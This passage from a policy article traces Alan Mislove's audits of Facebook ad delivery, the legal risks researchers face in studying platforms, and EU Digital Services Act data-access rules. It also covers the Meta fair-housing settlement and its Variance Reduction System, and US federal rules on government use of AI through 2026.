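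Casten noted that researchers would have to get consent from every participant. Mislove accepted that this would make some studies harder, but said his group was used to recruiting volunteers. The larger problem is that volunteers may not be typical, and their records would show what they saw but not who else saw it. This right would be useful for supplementing and checking the platform's data, but a poor substitute for it.

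Edelson proposed a different measure, a safe harbor that she and the Knight First Amendment Institute had called for. It would protect researchers who collect data directly from platforms, provided that they handle the data responsibly and a university ethics board supervises their work. Edelson acknowledged that it would not give anyone access to data. But it would reduce the risk of projects like hers, which discovered that Facebook's official archive was incomplete. Data that platforms publish because a law requires it could also be incomplete, and this might go unnoticed if nobody is free to check the data independently.

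In 2016 Mislove, Christo Wilson and others sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Mislove and Wilson wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious employers and job seekers. The sites' terms of service prohibited false accounts, and the law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. The researchers feared prosecution and argued that applying the law to them would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

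In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal district court in Washington ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so the planned research would not violate the act. The court dismissed the case as moot without deciding the First Amendment question.

Mislove got the reading of the law that he needed, but no constitutional right to do such research. The ruling did not bind other courts or stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract. In June 2021, the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who misused a database, but it left open whether limits written only in a contract or policy can ever count under the law. When Mislove told Congress that his work carried "non-trivial risk," he cited his own lawsuit.

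### Privacy, trade secrets and other objections

Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that giving researchers access to data is inherently in tension with protecting users' privacy. The tension seems small for much of the data Mislove wants. The figures he receives as an advertiser are totals, such as the share of viewers who were women. If Facebook can safely give such figures to anyone who buys an ad, it can probably give them to researchers too.

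Even totals are not always safe. Mislove found that advertisers could extract private data from Facebook's own statistics. Records about individuals are riskier still. Bill Foster, the chairman, mentioned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Mislove answered in writing that scientists already have procedures for protecting the people they study. This only partly answers the concern, because the Cambridge Analytica data also came from someone who said he was doing research.

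Imana and colleagues offer a technical solution that would also protect trade secrets. Korolova, one of the three, worked with Mislove on the Facebook ad studies. They propose that the platform let an auditor query its relevance estimator, the software that predicts how much a given user will care about a given piece of content. An audit of a job ad would work like this:

1. The auditor sends the platform a test ad and a list of people whose gender or race the auditor already knows.
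2. The platform calculates how relevant the ad is to each person.
3. It adds random noise to the results, using a method called differential privacy, which limits how much the output can reveal about any one person.
4. It returns the distribution of noisy scores, and the auditor compares the groups.

The auditor never sees the source code, the model or the training data. The noise makes each score less informative, so the auditor needs a larger sample to be as confident in the result. For the fairness measure the researchers analyzed, the sample typically has to be about four times as large (4,000 people instead of 1,000, for example) and at most 6.34 times as large. That is a modest increase for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

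This design would measure the algorithm's prediction directly, which would avoid the uncertainty about cause that comes with view counts. But it would miss skew caused by differences in the price of reaching different groups. The auditor would also have to trust that the platform was running the same software on the test ad as on everyone else's ads, and could check this by buying a few ordinary ads and comparing the results. The proposal was only a design, and using it would require a platform's cooperation.

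The burden on small companies is easier to deal with. Foster worried that complicated rules would leave only the biggest platforms in business, and suggested lighter requirements for companies with fewer than about a million users. Edelson agreed that the requirements should probably apply only above a minimum size. She also argued that sending out data in a standard format would cost less than building the public websites that Facebook and Google already ran for their ads.

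Obernolte did not trust data that platforms hand over voluntarily. That is a good argument for Mislove's position, because a legal requirement can come with penalties for incomplete data. Obernolte was also sure that data ownership would not stop misinformation, because the companies make their money by keeping users engaged. He is probably right, but Mislove had proposed the data right to help research. Mislove said that, as a scientist, he needs to diagnose a problem before he can design a fix. If the business model is the problem, data on what the algorithm promotes would be some of the best evidence of that.

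### What the law gives researchers in 2026

Events since 2021 have borne out Mislove's warning about goodwill. Edelson had described Twitter's paid data feed as the most comprehensive dataset any large platform offered researchers. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) reports that Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023, began charging up to $5,000 a month and closed its program for academics. Meta, Facebook's owner, shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024. Researchers need approval to use the newer Meta Content Library.

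Congress has not passed the bills that would have changed this. Mislove endorsed the Social Media DATA Act of 2021, which would have made large platforms open detailed ad libraries to academics and the Federal Trade Commission, and a broader bill on discrimination by algorithms. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in December 2022 and again in 2023. It would have covered platforms with at least 25 million monthly users, and the National Science Foundation would have vetted researchers and their projects. It lapsed in January 2025.

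Bills like these are probably more realistic in the US than rules on how platforms deliver political ads. Broadcasters have to offer rival candidates airtime on equal terms, but Ali and colleagues think the First Amendment would probably prevent Congress from extending that rule to online platforms. They consider disclosure requirements the legally safest kind of regulation.

The European Union has gone much further. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish an archive of their ads and give researchers data, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The rules apply to services that reach about 45 million people a month in the EU. In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services covered.

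The ad archives meet only part of Mislove's request. The Act requires them to show the advertiser's main targeting criteria and how many people the ad reached, but not a breakdown of those people by gender or age. A researcher who wants to measure skew in delivery has to ask for more data under Article 40.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. They apply to the platform for data that is already public on it. For non-public data, such as the history of what a platform recommended to people, national regulators decide who qualifies, according to *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, titled *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Researchers outside Europe can apply if they study risks within the EU, so Mislove could in principle apply from Boston. The European Commission (2025) requires applicants to be independent from commercial interests and to disclose their funding.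 This is a stricter standard of independence than the one he gave Congress, which did not mention money.

The Commission enforced the public-data route in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X had delayed applications, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). Under the decision, platforms can't use contracts to ban eligible researchers from scraping, which gives those researchers part of the protection that Edelson wanted in the US.

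X then promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that allow scraping. The Commission approved this plan in July 2026, although its advisory board of national regulators considered it insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan. Elon Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced it will join his case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

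Meta and TikTok face similar accusations. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied any breach. TikTok replied that loosening its data safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and appeal decisions, but its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers.

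The route to non-public data is closest to what Mislove asked for, but it has been slow. It opened in October 2025, almost three years after the Act became law. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter reported the next day in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained data.

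One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and described the outcome in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven points. Among other things, the team had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests or shown that it could keep the data secure. Both requirements are reasonable, given Cambridge Analytica. But if researchers who helped test the procedure could not meet its requirements, a small university group with no legal staff will probably find it even harder.

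## How audit findings should shape regulation

At the 2021 hearing, Sean Casten grew frustrated that Facebook apparently knew it was causing harm and had chosen not to act. Mislove replied that diagnosis comes before remedy, and that outsiders did not yet have the tools for a diagnosis. He did not favor a particular remedy, but said that once researchers understood what the platforms were doing, they could develop "mitigations, regulations, whatever it is," according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript.

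Regulators need to know what is causing discrimination, because a remedy for the wrong cause may do little. A regulator can ban the targeting options that landlords use to exclude Black users, but the ban won't help if the delivery software is skewing the audience. Facebook's 2019 settlement with civil rights groups dealt mainly with targeting, and Mislove's group later found skew in the tool that Facebook had redesigned to comply with it.

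The principle's weakness is that a company can always ask for more research. Laura Edelson told the same hearing that Facebook's own staff had known for years that its algorithm promoted extremist content, and had known of fixes, but that the company rejected them because they might reduce engagement. If she was right, Facebook already understood the problem. Mislove's principle is a good reason to force companies to disclose data, but it does not justify putting off all other rules until outsiders have finished studying that data.

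In 2021 Mislove supported the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Doris Matsui had introduced that May. It would have banned platforms from using algorithms that discriminate by protected attributes in areas such as housing, jobs and credit. Platforms would also have had to explain to users what data their algorithms used, and keep records, which the Federal Trade Commission could inspect, of how they built and tested those algorithms. The bill lapsed, and its sponsors reintroduced it in July 2023, but it lapsed again in January 2025.

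Regulators have had to act under older laws instead. On his website, Mislove writes that his work "identified behaviors that were addressed in" two federal cases against Facebook. The official record supports that claim, but it does not show that his work caused either case, and he does not say it did.

### Phone numbers and the $5 billion settlement

In 2018, Giridhari Venkatadri, Mislove and colleagues investigated where Facebook got the contact details it used to target ads. Advertisers could upload a list of phone numbers, which Facebook would match to accounts. The team gave an account a phone number solely for two-factor authentication, which sends a code to the user's phone at login, and then uploaded the number as an advertiser. Facebook rounded its estimates of audience size, so the team used lists just below a rounding threshold, where one extra match would change the estimate.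 The estimate changed, which meant that Facebook was letting advertisers target users by a number they had provided for security.

In July 2019, the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook. It alleged, among other things, that Facebook had deceived users by asking for phone numbers for security without telling them it would also use the numbers for advertising. The resulting order includes a remedy specific to that finding, a ban on using such numbers for advertising.

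But the finding does not explain the size of the penalty, because the $5 billion was for violating a 2012 privacy order, mostly through practices such as letting apps collect data about users' friends. The commission charged the misuse of security numbers separately, as a deceptive practice, and it generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first offense of that kind.

### The fair-housing case

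The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) traces the second case to a complaint that a housing department official filed on August 13, 2018, about both ad targeting and ad delivery. The housing department charged Facebook on March 28, 2019. Ali, Mislove and colleagues published their delivery experiments days later, in April, so the published study cannot have prompted the charge. The agreement does not mention academic research in its account of how the case began.

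The study still mattered, because Facebook had denied there was any evidence against its delivery system. By the time the Justice Department sued in June 2022, researchers had published evidence on both delivery and Special Ad Audiences, the redesigned tool. In the settlement, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022 and to build a system to reduce skew in delivery.

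The case against Meta was the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. It set no precedent on whether skewed ad delivery is illegal, because Meta denied liability and settled before a court ruled. The obligation to change its software was a greater burden on Meta than the civil penalty of $115,054. That penalty was the legal maximum, as the U.S. Department of Justice notes on its page about the case, but Meta took in that much revenue about every half minute in 2022.

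### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta calls the new software the Variance Reduction System. The settlement required it only for housing ads, but Meta chose to extend it to job and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works:

1. The system identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days.
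2. It works out the make-up of that audience. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. People who have seen more ads count for more.
3. Once the ad is running, the system measures what share of the ad's impressions (the times it appears on a screen) has gone to each group.
4. It calculates the variance by adding up the differences between each group's eligible share and actual share, and dividing by two.
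5. It raises or lowers the ad's bid in later auctions to bring the two sets of shares closer together.

If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 65% of the impressions, women receive the other 35%. Each group's share of impressions is 15 percentage points away from its share of the audience, and the variance is half the sum of these two gaps, or 15%. To eliminate it, the system would have to move 15% of the impressions from men to women.

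It does so by multiplying the advertiser's bid. In the earlier example, the lumber ad lost the woman's auction because it was worth 1 cent and the winning ad was worth 2. If the system multiplied the bid by 2.5, the lumber ad would be worth 2.5 cents and would win.

The part of the software that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of the potential viewer and the latest measurement of variance, but it does not receive the viewer's race or gender. This can work only if the summary contains clues to race and gender. Such clues make it ineffective to withhold race and gender from an algorithm, but they also let Meta correct a skew without labeling each person at the auction.

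The targets set the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The two sides reported them to the court in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023). For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, they were:

| Measure | Maximum variance | Share of ads by April 2023 | Share of ads by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
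| Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% |

The targets were slightly lower when they included ads with 300 to 1,000 impressions. Even the final targets allow a lot of skew. If half of an ad's eligible audience is male, the ad can go 60% to men and still meet the 10% limit. Almost a fifth of housing ads can exceed that limit for race.

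### Meeting the target without removing the harm

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for a day each, with a budget of $20 per ad, and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were actually for things like a hair product, golf and universities, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads and the team needed unlabeled ads for comparison.

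The system did reduce skew. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. There was less gender skew to correct, as the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

These figures depend on an estimate, though, because the team could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They instead used the average make-up of the audiences that the system's own ads reached. If the system consistently delivered ads to an audience with the wrong make-up, this test would not reveal it. The experiment is good evidence that the system changes delivery and makes it more consistent, but weaker evidence that delivery matches the eligible audience.

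With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad, which researchers call leveling down. The settlement allows this because the variance depends only on each group's share. If a housing ad has 1,000 impressions among men and 600 among women, and the eligible audience is evenly split, Meta could meet the target by cutting the men's impressions to 600 without showing the ad to women any more often.

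Counting impressions can also hide a skewed audience. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the ad has no gender variance by that count. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that a regulator should count the people reached instead. She wrote the guide for Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights.

Ebadolahi also wants a goal that does not depend on past ad delivery. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, but in the last month each man saw 60 ads and each woman saw 40. Meta's formula treats this audience as 60% male, so an ad that goes 60% to men gets a perfect score. This is partly reasonable, because people who spend more time on Facebook give it more chances to show them ads. But if the old delivery system showed women fewer ads, the formula makes that disparity part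 of the standard for the new one.

Every ad above the minimum size counts equally toward the target, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues examined almost 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes figures on how widely they run. The largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could exempt its biggest campaigns, correct the rest and still meet the 81% target for race. The researchers describe this as a loophole but do not accuse Meta of using it.

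Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica that the settlement showed that eliminating algorithmic bias had "never been a question of feasibility", only of will. The test partly supports him. When the team split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the ads usually reached more people in every group than they did under Meta's system. Housing advertisers are not allowed to do this themselves, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes.

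The result for job and credit ads is more troubling. With the system off, 60–65% of the hair product ad's impressions went to Black users. That share fell to 43–44% when the team labeled it as a housing ad, but only to 55–60% when they labeled it as a job or credit ad. Although the team tested only one ad this way, the system seems to have changed delivery far less where no court had set a target.

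### What the official reviewer could see

The settlement also required an outside reviewer to check Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. Meta gave Guidehouse tables showing how many impressions each group had received for each housing ad, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and compared the results with the targets. According to Imana and colleagues, it did not run test ads and had no direct access to Meta's internal data or any information on costs.

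Guidehouse's review was more than a formality because the targets were public, a court could enforce them, and the settlement let Guidehouse request more information and take disputes to the two sides and ultimately to the court. But recalculating Meta's figures can catch little besides arithmetic errors. If Meta had counted impressions incorrectly, Guidehouse would have had little chance of noticing.

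Other rules now give auditors more access. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year, and that auditors need access to internal systems and testing environments to do it properly. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims by US states over teenagers' use of its platforms. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to relevant data, systems, records and staff, and will report to a committee of state attorneys general. Most of the settlement's obligations last 10 years.

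The housing settlement was much shorter and was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the two sides extended it, it no longer prevents Meta from loosening the system or switching it off. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but someone would have to detect a new skew and bring a new case. The Justice Department's page on the case lists reviewer reports only up to December 2024.

### Rules for the government's own AI

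Mislove joined the White House in January 2023 as assistant director for data and democracy. A few months earlier, the White House had published its nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for safe systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. Mislove told Stening (2023), in *Northeastern professor headed to White House's Office of Science Technology Policy*, that the blueprint set out "guidelines and ideal properties" for automated systems.

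Mislove later told Pérez Colomé that he had contributed to President Biden's executive order on AI. One of his main tasks was to help define the practices that government agencies must follow when they use AI. A central point was to notify people when an algorithm makes a decision that could harm them and to give them a chance to appeal.

Biden signed the order in October 2023. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued a memo that made much of this mandatory for agencies. Before using AI in a way that could affect people's rights, an agency had to assess its impact, test it in realistic conditions and check it for discrimination. It then had to monitor the system, notify people of harmful decisions and offer human review. An agency that did not comply by December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver.

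In effect, the government required itself to carry out audits like those Mislove had been doing from outside. Unlike outside auditors, it could also switch off a system that failed. But the audits were internal, and an agency that wanted to keep a system had an obvious incentive to pass it. The rules also applied only to the government's use of AI, so they didn't cover Facebook's ads.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. His administration argued that the order had held back innovation with onerous government control. Despite this criticism, the budget office kept several of the memo's requirements when it replaced the memo in April 2025. For "high-impact" uses, agencies still had to test systems in advance, assess and monitor their impact, and offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The new memo dropped the specific requirements to check for unequal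 treatment of different groups and to notify people of harmful decisions. Dropping the notice requirement weakens the right to appeal, because people who don't know that an algorithm was involved are less likely to challenge its decision.

### Evidence of unequal effects

A bigger change for Mislove's kind of evidence came later that month, when Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact. Disparate impact is when a neutral rule has unequal effects on different groups without sufficient justification. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own civil rights rules for organizations that receive federal money.

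External audits are well suited to proving unequal effects. The 2019 experiments showed that ads with identical targeting reached different audiences, but no experiment on Facebook's ads can show what its engineers intended. A government that acts only against intentional discrimination has much less use for such findings.

Audit findings still have some legal use. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and an executive order cannot change that, so states and private plaintiffs can still sue. The case against Meta also did not depend on disparate impact alone, because the Justice Department alleged that Meta had intentionally designed algorithms that relied on protected attributes. But to prove intent, a plaintiff would probably need internal documents as well as an audit.

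### Can audits keep up?

Mislove told Pérez Colomé that it takes months or years to understand one of these systems, and that it may change while researchers are still designing their experiment. The housing case shows how slow the whole process can be. Mislove and his co-authors published their evidence in April 2019. Meta introduced its correction in January 2023, and the first independent test of that correction appeared in June 2025, a year before the settlement was due to end.

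Regulators can reduce this problem by setting targets for results instead of for particular software. A limit on variance still applies after Meta rewrites its delivery algorithm, whereas a ban on a particular targeting tool may become irrelevant. The choice of target is very important. Meta's system met the settlement's targets, but the main faults that Imana and colleagues found were in things the settlement did not measure, such as cost and the number of people reached. A trial with independent testers before the targets became final might have revealed some of these faults.

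In the same interview, in November 2024, Mislove said he would have been more pessimistic five years earlier, because people then had no idea what was going on, but the public had since become more aware of algorithms. His hopeful forecast was that governments were seriously grappling with the subject and would find a balance in five or ten years. He also gave a pessimistic forecast, that governments would struggle to keep up because the systems are advancing so quickly and the companies are so powerful.

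The EU's audits and fines give some support to the hopeful forecast, and the slow progress of the housing case supports the pessimistic one. Neither forecast included the main reason for the US retreat in 2025, which was that a new administration chose to weaken both the government's rules for its own use of AI and a legal theory that suited audit evidence.
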